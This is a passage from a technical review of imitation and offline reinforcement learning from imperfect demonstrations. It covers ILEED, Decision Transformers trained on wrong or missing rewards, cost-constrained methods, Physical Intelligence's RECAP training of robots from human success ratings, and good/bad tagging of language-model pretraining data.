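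Neither result shows a policy beating its best demonstrator. To test whether one could, the researchers let expertise vary with the situation and combined three grid-world tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted mostly at random in the other two. When they chose well only 1% of the time outside their speciality, the best demonstrator's average reward was 0.44 and ILEED's was 0.70. This advantage shrank and then disappeared as the demonstrators' skills became more even. When they acted well half the time outside their speciality, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator scored 0.90.

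The equation treats bad behaviour as random, but a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time does not look random. Later work shows this weakness. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) took their bad examples from an early version of a trained agent, which behaved consistently but poorly. Six simulated demonstrators each mixed good and bad actions in different proportions. When the proportion of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, ILEED scored 1,428 on the simulated ant, hardly better than plain cloning at 1,342.

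Pan and colleagues' own method scored 6,085. It trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because the demonstrators mix the same two kinds of behaviour in different proportions, these predictions can be used to group actions of the same kind. A scoring network built on the predictions then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The method also worked when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, so that any vote would favour the bad behaviour. In that setting, its return on four simulated bodies was 1.4 to 3.3 times the demonstrations' average.

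It could do this because a person told it which kind was good. The mathematics separates the two kinds of behaviour but is symmetric between them, so the network may swap good and bad. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a handful of actions, and flip every score if most of the checks disagree. They used five checks and found that one worked about as well. They also set a parameter in the second stage of training to match the true share of good actions, which is more information about quality that a user would have to guess.

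### Pretraining without rewards

Return-conditioned methods can also postpone the use of reward labels. In *Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a version of the Decision Transformer that is conditioned on a summary of what happened next instead of a return. One network compresses the next stretch of the recording into a short list of numbers, z. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and z, and another network learns which values of z are likely in each situation. None of this uses rewards. The policy can reproduce many kinds of recorded behaviour, depending on the z it is given, but this training does not determine which kind to choose.

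A second phase reintroduces rewards. The policy practises for 200,000 steps and receives a reward at each, and another network learns to predict the return for each z. From then on, the software draws a batch of possible futures, picks the one with the highest predicted return and conditions the policy on it, so the user doesn't have to choose a target.

Xie and colleagues compared this with a Decision Transformer pretrained on the same recordings with their rewards. Across eight datasets of simulated movement, the recordings averaged 39.4 points. Before the second phase, the policy pretrained without rewards scored 48.4, well below the 69.2 of the policy pretrained with them. After the second phase, in which practice supplied rewards, the gap had closed, with scores of 64.9 and 63.8 respectively.

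The apparent improvement on the demonstrators without any reward, to 48.4, probably arises because training draws on long recordings more often than short ones. In the hopper, walker and ant tasks, a fall ends the episode, so long recordings tend to be good ones, and the rule about falling seems to have acted as an unintended quality label. The cheetah task has no such rule, and there the policy's average before any rewards was 33.8, almost the same as the 33.9 for its data.

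Postponing the rewards also helps when the task changes. When Xie and colleagues changed the task in the second phase, for example by rewarding the cheetah for jumping, the policy pretrained without rewards averaged 67.1 over four new tasks, compared with 25.4 for the one pretrained with the old rewards. The recordings were equally useful for running and jumping, and only the rewards determined which one the policy would do.

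### When most demonstrators share the bad habit

Suppose the robot leaves parcels on wet doorsteps in nine of the ten courier shifts, and in the tenth it rings the bell and waits. A plain clone would leave a parcel in the rain about 90% of the time. Sampled at low temperature, it would nearly always do so, which makes it worse than the average demonstrator. Majority voting can lower accuracy in the same way. If three demonstrators are each independently right at 40% of junctions, their majority is right at only 35.2%.

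D-REX would have the same problem. A robot that drives at random rarely gets a parcel to a doorstep, so wet parcels on doorsteps would be more common in the less noisy runs. The learned reward would probably assign them a higher value, and the agent would then try to leave more. ILEED would treat the nine shifts that agree as skilled and the tenth as a beginner's.

More shifts with the same habit would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Brown and colleagues cite proofs that behaviour alone does not identify the reward behind it, whether the demonstrator is good or bad. So labels are not logically necessary for beating a demonstrator, and a designer can get a large improvement without them where people's mistakes are scattered. But the designer still needs some true belief about how good behaviour differs from bad in the data.

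That belief may be easy to supply. If the shifts differ enough for a method like Pan and colleagues' to separate ringing the bell from leaving the parcel, one customer's opinion about one wet parcel could be enough to decide which to copy.

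## What the labels must say and what the demonstrations supply

That customer would be judging a delivery that had already happened. A reward function for the same robot would also have to score deliveries nobody has made yet, including ones made in ways nobody has imagined. The main advantage of labels over a reward function is that they only have to cover what has already happened. Labels may also need to specify less because the demonstrators' habits can protect things the labels leave out.

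### Judging recorded behaviour

If the courier robot learned by trial and error and earned a point for each parcel left at a door, its designer would have to anticipate that it might throw parcels from the road or deliver one parcel five times. Labels are assigned after a shift, so the labeler can watch what happened and mark the shift down for something that no rule mentioned, and ten shifts need only ten labels.

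Labels can also be less detailed. One bit per trajectory was enough in the key-and-door task. Labels can even be ranks. A manager who can't put a number on a shift may still know that Tuesday's went better than Monday's, and enough such comparisons would rank all ten shifts.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how useful a ranking of clips is in simulated robot-arm tasks. A program compared recorded clips of 25 steps and reported which had the higher true reward, or a tie if the rewards were close. To place each new clip in a ranked list, the method compares it with a clip in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Its place also determines how it ranks against many clips it was never compared with. A network then learns a reward from the lists, and a value-based method called Implicit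 Q-Learning learns a policy from that reward.

Across eight tasks, the policies succeeded in 86% of attempts with the true rewards, 75% with 500 comparisons and 83% with 1,000. When the network learned from 500 separate pairs instead of lists, the success rate was 54%. Success also fell as the comparisons became coarser and the program rated more clips as tied. In one task, it fell to about the level of separate pairs.

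Value-based methods like this one share the saving, because they too need scores only for recorded steps. The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Where the scores must be right | Least detailed score that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by trial and error | Anywhere the agent may go | A rule that can score new behaviour |
| Value-based learning from recordings | Recorded steps | Usually a score per step, which a network can estimate from comparisons |
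| Return-conditioned imitation | Recorded trajectories | One score or rank per trajectory |
| Filtered cloning | Recorded trajectories | Keep or discard |
| Behaviour cloning | Nowhere | None, apart from the choice of demonstrators |

### Norms that nobody wrote down

The analogy with typical pictures of cats comes with a related argument about unwritten norms. Suppose people record themselves cleaning a house, and the label counts the rooms they finish. The label doesn't measure damage to vases, but people dislike breaking them, so no recording contains a broken vase. An agent that maximised the number of rooms would have no reason to go round a vase in its way, but a policy that copies the recordings will usually go round it, because every recorded cleaner did. The same applies to many other norms that nobody thought to write down.

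Imitation methods in general have this advantage, including behaviour cloning and filtered cloning. It depends on three conditions, and there is experimental evidence about each.

The norm has to hold in the data, as results from a benchmark of simulated robots and cars suggest. Each recording in the benchmark has a return and a cost, which counts violations such as entering a hazardous area or exceeding a speed limit. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), clones trained on all the recordings incurred 3.4 times the permitted cost on average over 17 tasks, while clones trained only on recordings that stayed within the permitted cost incurred 0.74 times that amount. The second group received no information about costs, so it learned the norm only through the choice of recordings. Its average return was also lower, at 0.40 instead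 of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the best return in the data.

The norm also has to hold among the high-scoring recordings. Suppose a vase breaks in 20 of 1,000 recordings. A plain clone would break one in about 2% of its runs, and asking for more rooms would not change that if breakages were unrelated to speed. But the cleaners who finish the most rooms may be hurrying, in which case selecting for speed also selects for breakages. If 16 of the 20 breakages are among the 40 recordings with the highest room count, a policy asked for that count would break a vase in 40% of its runs, even though the label does not include breakages.

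Some of the benchmark's tasks create this conflict by rewarding a simulated robot for running forward and assigning a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Beyond a certain point, a higher return therefore means more speeding. A policy trained to imitate all the hopper recordings incurred 6.4 times the permitted cost.

In other datasets, high returns tend to come with other good outcomes. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) trains a Decision Transformer to set traffic signals so that emergency vehicles get through. In its recordings, the correlation between an episode's return and the total length of the queues was −0.73, so episodes with high returns tended to have short queues. Asking for a high return would therefore mostly have been good for other drivers, even if no label had taken them into account.

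The researchers could calculate this correlation only because they had counted the queues. If a designer relies on the demonstrators to protect something that the labels omit, somebody has to check at least some of the highest-scoring recordings for violations to find out whether they protect it, and that checking is a form of labelling.

Finally, the policy has to stay in situations similar to those in the recordings. On one task, where a simulated car earns reward by driving in circles inside a boundary, even a policy cloned from rule-abiding recordings incurred 3.4 times the permitted cost. None of those recordings exceeded the limit, so the policy's own small errors presumably took it across the boundary.

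Li and colleagues had similar trouble with circling. They deleted every recorded step that incurred a cost and trained value-based methods on the rest, again without any information about costs. One of these methods stayed within the cost limit on nine of 16 tasks, but on the four circling tasks its cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that safe circling is hard to learn from these data, since methods designed for safety also did poorly. Another possible reason is that deleting a violation leaves the steps that led up to it in the data.

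### Training on wrong rewards

A more drastic test of what demonstrations supply is to train a method on the wrong rewards and see whether it still behaves well. Li and colleagues did this with five methods on 15 datasets of simulated movement and 15 robot-arm tasks, training about 16,000 agents. For each dataset, they compared the true rewards with three replacements: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They gave the Decision Transformer a target from the top 10% of returns, calculated from the rewards it had trained on, so with reversed rewards they were in effect asking for the worst behaviour in the data.

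The table gives true performance on three of the movement datasets, on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). ATAC is a value-based method that uses pessimistic value estimates for actions the recordings don't cover.

| Data (score of a plain clone) | Method | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre hopping (53.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
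| | Conservative Q-Learning | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| | Decision Transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopping by many different policies (26.7) | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | Conservative Q-Learning | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| | Decision Transformer | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Mediocre and expert running (67.9) | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | Conservative Q-Learning | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
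| | Decision Transformer | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

ATAC's results on mediocre hopping are the strangest. The true reward function rewards the hopper for staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed one penalizes both. Yet agents trained on the reversed reward stayed up for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the recordings.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. A recording stops early if the agent touches the lava, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The longest recordings are therefore the ones that end at the key. A pessimistic method treats running out of data as the worst possible outcome, so it prefers places from which recordings continue, and here those are the good places. Li and colleagues call this preference a "survival instinct". They prove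 that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem

maximise the return on the recorded rewards, while never leaving the situations and actions in the data.

If every policy that stays within the data is good by the true reward, it hardly matters which rewards the method maximises.

The missing preference comes from whoever decided when a recording should end. The rule that a fall ends the hopper's episode again acts as a quality label. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall so that falling would not count as behaviour the data covered. In the robot-arm tasks, they ended each recording when the arm reached its goal. Without this change, they note, successes and failures would all have lasted 500 steps, and the data would not, in general, have favoured success. They also used true scores to choose among up to four settings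 for each value-based method. So even though the agents trained on useless rewards, the experiment contained some information about what counts as good.

This explanation doesn't apply to the Decision Transformer, which has no pessimism. Over 14 of the movement datasets, its average score was 62.5 with true rewards, 60.6 with zeros, 61.1 with random rewards and 61.4 with reversed ones. True rewards beat every wrong version by more than two points on only one of the 14, the one of hopping by many different policies. On the remaining dataset, of expert running, all five methods reached expert level with wrong rewards.

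When every reward is zero, every recording has the same label, so the Decision Transformer is a behaviour clone that takes the last 20 steps as input. It scored 60.6 on average without rewards, compared with 49.7 for the ordinary clone. Most of the Decision Transformer's advantage over ordinary cloning in this experiment therefore did not come from its labels. One possible source is the additional input from recent steps.

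The results with reversed rewards suggest the same thing. On the mixture of mediocre and expert running, a policy that followed its label would have run at the mediocre level, scoring in the low 40s, but the Decision Transformer scored 78.3. Li and colleagues describe a fall in performance on these data, but it happened to other methods. The Decision Transformer seems to have copied the recordings regardless of its labels, as it did in several of the tests that varied the target. Its lead over cloning on such data may therefore owe less to the labels than it first appears, although the targets here came from a general rule and were not tuned to each dataset.

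Changing the rewards made just as little difference in the robot-arm tasks. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 59% of attempts with true rewards, 59% with zeros and 60% with reversed rewards, while the ordinary clone succeeded in 71%. The recordings came from a program written to solve each task, mostly with noise added to its actions, so there was little incompetent behaviour to copy.

Other researchers had noticed the effect earlier. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that on many standard datasets, replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant worked as well as using the true rewards, or better. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reported the same but found that rewards matter when the data are highly varied or come from several tasks.

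A later test supports this limit. *Listwise Reward Estimation* needed data on which wrong rewards would fail, so it used recordings of agents in training, from their early attempts until they succeeded about half the time. It then trained Implicit Q-Learning with the same three wrong rewards. Average success over the eight tasks fell from 86% with true rewards to 10% with zeros, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with reversed ones. Both studies included the task of closing a box. With recordings from the scripted program, Implicit Q-Learning closed the box in 58% of attempts with true rewards and 54% with zeros. With recordings of agents in training, the figures were 93% and 0.5%. The later study did not test the Decision Transformer.

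These results suggest that bad labels do little harm when nearly everything in the recordings is acceptable, because it then matters little which part a policy copies. Labels are useful when the recordings vary in quality. Collecting more varied data therefore gives return conditioning something to select from, but it also weakens the protection against bad labels. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for value-based methods, arguing that varied data can do harm without good rewards.

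The protection also extends to unwanted habits. Li and colleagues warn that methods that stay close to their data can pick up racial, gender or other social biases from it, and that relabelling the data with a different reward will not easily correct these biases.

### A separate label for costs

If the demonstrators can't be trusted to respect a norm, the designer can name the norm and label the recordings for violations of it. This loses part of the appeal of the vase argument, because someone now has to think of the norm in advance. But the policy can still learn from recordings of every kind. The Constrained Decision Transformer labels each step with the future cost as well as the future reward, and the user requests a value for each. In the traffic-signal system, a dispatcher would enter one number for how urgent the emergency is and another for how much disruption other drivers can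 tolerate.

The policy is trained to match both numbers, even when the user means one of them as a limit. Suppose a courier company will tolerate at most three close passes per shift, so the user requests a cost of 3. Given that request, the policy has learned to reproduce shifts with exactly three close passes. A shift with none would be better for the company, but in training such shifts were labeled with a cost of 0. If the policy misses its target equally often in both directions, it will also exceed the limit on many shifts.

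Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as treating two different things alike. A cost limit determines which policies are allowed, and a return ranks those policies. They illustrate the problem with a simulated vehicle that earns more reward for going faster but is penalized above a speed of 10. A policy that learned only from runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. One that also learned from slower runs kept a margin below the limit.

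Asking for two numbers at once also makes it less likely that any recording fits the request. Only one of the ten courier shifts truly has 8 deliveries, and it has three close passes. A request for 8 deliveries and no close passes matches nothing, and the training loss does not determine which half of the request the policy will give up. Bai and colleagues make the dependence on matching recordings precise. Let α be the smallest probability, over starting situations, that the demonstrators produce exactly the requested return and cost. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and H the number of steps. Under idealised assumptions, the average return and cost can miss the request by at most a constant times

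ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If 10% of the recordings match the request, the bracket is 12. If 1% match, it is 102, so the guarantee is 8.5 times looser. If none match, there is no guarantee. As printed, the inequality for cost only limits how far the cost can fall below the request, but safety depends on how far the cost can rise above it. Bai and colleagues nevertheless treat the inequality as covering the mismatch in general.

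Su and colleagues change the labels so that requesting a cost equal to the limit covers any cost up to it. They discard the recordings whose total cost C exceeds the limit κ and raise the cost label at every step of the rest by κ − C. With a limit of three close passes, a shift with one close pass now starts with a label of 3 instead of 1 and ends with 2 instead of 0. A label of 3 at the start then means "three or fewer", and the policy learns from all the permitted shifts. The table compares results on 21 simulated tasks, with each cost divided by its limit.

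| Method | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only recordings within the limit | 17 of 21 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 9 of 21 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| Su and colleagues' method | 19 of 21 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Much of the safety seems to come from discarding the bad recordings, since the simple filter does nearly as well on cost. The new labels mainly recover some of the return that the filter loses. Su and colleagues' method fails on two tasks, both of them circling tasks. Because the method filters and relabels the data for one limit, a company that changed its limit would have to train again. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it, which is more acceptable for traffic queues than for injuries.

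Bai and colleagues still let users request different cost limits from one policy. During training, they give more weight to recordings with high returns and low costs. They also train two networks to estimate the return and cost that will follow an action, and use the estimates to push the policy towards actions with high returns and low costs. The penalty for cost rises when the estimated cost is above a reference level. Over 34 tasks, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limit on 11, while their method exceeded it on five. On nine driving tasks, average cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71 of the limit and average return rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

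This improvement brings back the optimisation of learned estimates, which is a drawback for anyone who chose imitation to avoid it.

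## Human success ratings as labels for robots

Most of the labels described so far came from a reward already programmed into a simulator or game. A robot folding laundry in a home has no such score, so a person has to judge whether it did the job. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used such judgements to train π∗0.6, a model it released in November 2025. The paper of the same name (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its training method, RECAP. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and produces movements for a pair of robot arms. People gave demonstrations, corrections and a verdict of success or failure on each attempt. One formula turned the verdicts into rewards for every task, and nobody wrote a separate reward function for a good espresso or a neat shirt.

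### From a verdict to a label on each action

Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks, followed by demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts that task hundreds of times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In the company's evaluations, raters judged each attempt on several quality measures, and the researchers combined these into a single verdict. Amin and colleagues mention only a success label for training, but raters presumably judged the training attempts in a similar way.

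The formula gives a reward at each step of an attempt:

- −1 at every step before the last;
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded;
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant.

The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so a successful fold lasting 100 seconds has a return of about −5,000. If C were 10,000, a failed attempt of the same length would have a return of about −15,000. (The researchers rescale these numbers for each task to lie between −1 and 0.)

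A second network, the value network, learns to predict the remaining return from the images and the instruction. RECAP needs this prediction because the success rating comes at the end of an attempt, often long after the mistake. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and later struggles to insert it. If the value network has been trained on enough such attempts, its prediction should fall at the bad grip, before the robot struggles with the insertion.

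The advantage of an action comes from comparing two predictions one second apart:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that success is 600 steps away, and 50 steps later predicts that it is 530 steps away. The advantage is −50 − 530 + 600 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 580 steps, the advantage would be −30.

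For each action, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these labels in the input. When the robot is working, the input includes "Advantage: positive".

RECAP therefore labels individual actions, whereas return conditioning in its simplest form gives a whole trajectory one score. Some actions in a failed attempt can be labelled positive, so the policy can learn from them. But the designer has to rely on a learned value estimate. Amin and colleagues derive the method from a form of reward maximisation that penalises departures from recorded behaviour, though the policy doesn't search for the action with the highest estimated value.

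### Decisions about what counts as good

The reward formula is short and general, but people still had to make several decisions about what the robot should value.

| Decision | Choice in RECAP |
|---|---|
| What makes an attempt a success | Depends on the task: for espresso, finishing every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as a spill |
| How to combine the quality ratings | Several measures become one yes or no |
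| How bad failure is compared with delay | One large constant for failure, and 1 for each step |
| Which actions count as positive | About 30% in pre-training and usually about 40% of the robot's own later attempts, but 10% for T-shirts and shorts |
| How to treat human corrections | Always positive |
| How to treat demonstrations of the chosen task | All positive during the first fine-tuning |

Rating each attempt only as a success or a failure loses information. A robot that spills the coffee and a robot that delivers it late, after 201 seconds, incur the same penalty, even though most customers would prefer the late coffee.

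The constant C determines how much time the robot should spend to avoid failing. Suppose a quick way of folding takes 3,000 steps and fails one time in ten, while a careful way takes 4,000 steps and never fails. The quick way has an average return of −3,000 − 0.1 × C, and the careful way has −4,000. The careful way has the higher return only if C is more than 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds of work. Whether C should be that large depends on how much a failure harms the people nearby, since a badly folded shirt wastes a minute of someone's time but a spilled hot drink can burn them.

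The choice of threshold for "positive" also reflects a preference. On T-shirts and shorts, policies trained on good demonstrations usually succeeded but were slow, so the researchers raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the actions with the highest advantage are mostly those that save time.

Other researchers may not have used the same threshold. In their main text, Amin and colleagues set it at the 30th percentile of the value network's predictions, which could mean that 70% of actions are positive, but in their appendix they report that about 30% are. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) marked the top 70% as positive when they reproduced the labelling rule in *ALIGN* to compare it with their own.

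Human corrections bypass the value network. During some attempts, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. RECAP labels everything the operator does as positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The rule lets a person teach the robot something that the value network would have rated badly, but it also labels the operator's bad habits as positive.

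### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model before practice, when it had learned only from pre-training and demonstrations of the task. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Practice | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by about 50% |
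| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 attempts without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 attempts without corrections, 429 with | More than doubled |
| Box assembly | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with | Fell after the first round, about doubled after the second |

Failures roughly halved on varied laundry and espresso, the two tasks with the largest gains. Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except varied laundry. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

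These gains combine the effects of practice, corrections and conditioning. To isolate the effect of conditioning, the researchers used two other methods to train policies on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to high-advantage ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly raises the probability of high-advantage actions and lowers that of others, while limiting how much the policy can change.

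RECAP had by far the highest throughput. Advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but produced slow policies. PPO was stable only with a tight limit on how much the policy could change, and then it performed poorly. Both advantage-weighted regression and PPO struggled to improve on the policy from before practice, even though they had a slight advantage in using data collected by RECAP's improving policies. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts, and here it had to learn from old ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence about reusing recordings than about PPO in general.

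All three methods depended on the same human judgments of success. Conditioning made better use of them, but people still had to make just as many.

Other teams have since rebuilt RECAP. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a model for desktop tasks, also converts outcome labels into rewards and adds "Advantage: positive" to the instruction. It follows an open-source reproduction of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used the same reproduction for a comparison because the official code was not available when that paper was submitted.

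### A stricter definition of a folded shirt

In the ordinary T-shirt and shorts test, an attempt succeeds if the robot folds one item and stacks it in the corner of the table within 200 seconds. Amin and colleagues also ran a stricter test to see whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, again within 200 seconds. They laid the shirt flat in a position from which the policy had often failed before practice. After two rounds of RECAP, with 600 attempts in each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

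The reward formula was the same as before and contains no term for collars. A stricter verdict can still change a movement in the middle of an attempt, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 5,000 steps remain and the next 50 decide which way the collar will face. From this point, 40% of attempts end with the collar facing down. Let C be 10,000, and suppose the value network predicts perfectly.

| Definition of success | Collar | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
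|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any neat fold | Up | −5,000 | −4,950 | 0 |
| Any neat fold | Down | −5,000 | −4,950 | 0 |
| Collar must face up | Up | −9,000 | −4,950 | +4,000 |
| Collar must face up | Down | −9,000 | −14,950 | −6,000 |

Under the looser definition, the two movements are equally good, so asking for a positive advantage doesn't separate them. Under the stricter one, the first movement gets a positive label and the second a negative one. The rater only has to look at the finished shirt and doesn't need to identify which movement caused the problem.

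A rater can see at a glance how far the collar of a crumpled shirt is from the centre, but to put the same rule in a reward function, a programmer would need code that finds the collar in a camera image and measures that distance.

But somebody had to notice that collars mattered and decide that a shirt with its collar facing down was a failure, not just a slightly worse success. The demonstrations weren't enough to establish this, since the policy trained on them often failed this test. With the looser definition, raters could have marked all 1,200 attempts as successes even if every collar faced down. If turning the collar up takes extra time, practice would then even have favoured leaving it down, because each step carries a penalty of 1.

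The same could happen with a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose the robot pulls hard on the neckline to flatten shirts quickly, which gradually stretches them. The folded shirt looks fine, so the rater approves it. Each round of practice would then make hard pulling more common, because it saves time.

Amin and colleagues did not report results for two rounds of practice with the looser definition, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone. They also used only one shirt and one starting position, and the result doesn't show whether the robot would take the same care with other shirts.

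It is also unclear whether the training data included corrections. According to the main text, the robot learned without corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with corrections for this test. If the corrections were used in training, operators taught the robot about collars directly as well as through the verdicts. Either way, the information came from people who already knew what they wanted.

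Conditioning only reweights recorded actions, so the recordings also had to include some attempts that met the new standard. If the original policy had never left a collar facing up, an operator would have had to demonstrate it.

### Rating how the robot did the task

The company's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses human ratings more directly. The policy was given several labels for each recording. People scored the quality of the whole episode from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes, while software measured the episode's duration. When the robot is working, the input specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of that task.

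This method is closer to return-conditioned imitation than RECAP is, because it turns the ratings into labels without a reward formula or a value network. As with separate labels for reward and cost, the user sets the trade-off between speed and quality by choosing which labels to ask for. The raters still need to agree on what deserves a 5.

The single general model matched the specialised π∗0.6 policies on their own tasks and had higher throughput on varied laundry and box assembly. It did worse on all of these tasks without the labels. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports another test in which the researchers added more recordings of lower average quality. The model kept improving with quality labels but got worse without them.

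These results don't show that 1-to-5 ratings could replace RECAP. The new model trained partly on recordings of π∗0.6 practising, so it learned from behaviour that the earlier verdicts had shaped. Leaving out all the recordings of robots working on their own also lowered performance on every task.

### Producing the labels automatically

Rating every recording is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it with a network. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the human task easier by having annotators mark whether the robot made progress, went backwards or did neither between two moments in a recording. One person could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift this way, compared with 100 when marking where each stage of the task began and ended. A network trained on these answers then labelled more than 400,000 samples in the same time.

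Mao and colleagues used the labels as weights on the recordings, not as an input to the policy. Their policy succeeded in 99.4% of attempts to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box, compared with 62.1% for plain cloning of all 972 recordings.

The people who answer the first questions still decide what counts as progress. If a robot unfolds a finished shirt to turn its collar up, an annotator who doesn't care about collars will probably mark this as going backwards. The network would then judge every other recording by the same standard.

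Wang and colleagues' method, ALIGN, uses no ratings in training. It takes two frames from an ordinary demonstration and labels the pair positive if the second came more than 30 frames, or one second, after the first. A network learns to predict this label from the images. The network then compares each moment in a new set of recordings with the moment 50 frames earlier, and labels the later moment negative if the robot doesn't seem to have made progress. The policy trains on these labels, much as in RECAP.

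The policy recordings for each task included 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately fumbled and tried again. In 30 attempts per task, ALIGN stacked bowls 90% of the time and hung up a key 57% of the time. The success rates of the best rival method that also used advantage labels were 57% and 33%. Some of the difference came from feeding the label directly into the part of the network that produces movements. When the label was instead put in the written instruction, as in RECAP, ALIGN's success rates were 70% and 40%.

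On a third task, opening a wardrobe door, Wang and colleagues also tested a filter that discarded the 5.7% of frames with negative labels. Over 50 attempts each, plain cloning of all the data succeeded 34% of the time, the filter 76% and ALIGN 86%. As in the simulated tasks, a simple filter achieved most of the improvement over plain cloning.

ALIGN replaces ratings with the assumption that later moments in ordinary demonstrations are better than earlier ones. People still have to choose demonstrations where this is true. Wang and colleagues also needed human annotations of fumbles and failures to check the labels. They note that the labels measure progress through the task and can't distinguish excellent actions from barely acceptable ones. If some demonstrators left the collar facing down, their folds would still count as progress.

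*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) sorts videos of demonstrations into groups by similarity and labels each group, without deciding which style of behaviour is best. In a clothes-folding task, one group of videos showed a crooked garment being straightened before it was folded, and another showed the cloth being smoothed afterwards. A separate network learns which label to use from the reward for each attempt, so the choice of style still depends on human judgement or a programmed test of success.

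A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also supply the ratings. *RoboReward* (Lee, 2026) trains such models on videos of real robots. Because most of the available videos show successes, it creates examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting the video off before the robot finishes. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, rewards from the resulting model worked better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people.

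A model trained on such examples learns to recognise when a task is wrong or unfinished. If the instruction only says to fold the shirt, a shirt folded with its collar facing down is neither. The model might well check the collar if the instruction mentioned it, but someone would have to think to mention it.

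## Written feedback as labels for language models

A comment such as "neat, but the collar faces down" explains why a rater marked a folded shirt as a failure, which the mark alone doesn't do. A language model can take such a comment as input as easily as a number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim that comments can replace rewards. Its method extends an older one that uses a single word as the label.

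### Tagging text as good or bad

Language models are first trained by behaviour cloning. In this stage, called pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, so it also learns to reproduce the insults, leaked addresses and bad code in that text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled the text before training. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, or each line of a program. The researchers put the tag "good" in front if the score reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise, then trained the network in the usual way. To use the model, they started each new text with "good".

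They tried this on small models, with 124 million parameters, using three scorers: a classifier for toxic language, a detector of personal information and a checker of style rules for Python code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of the model's texts was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tags. The tagged models did slightly better than ordinary ones on a reading comprehension test, but worse at solving programming problems.

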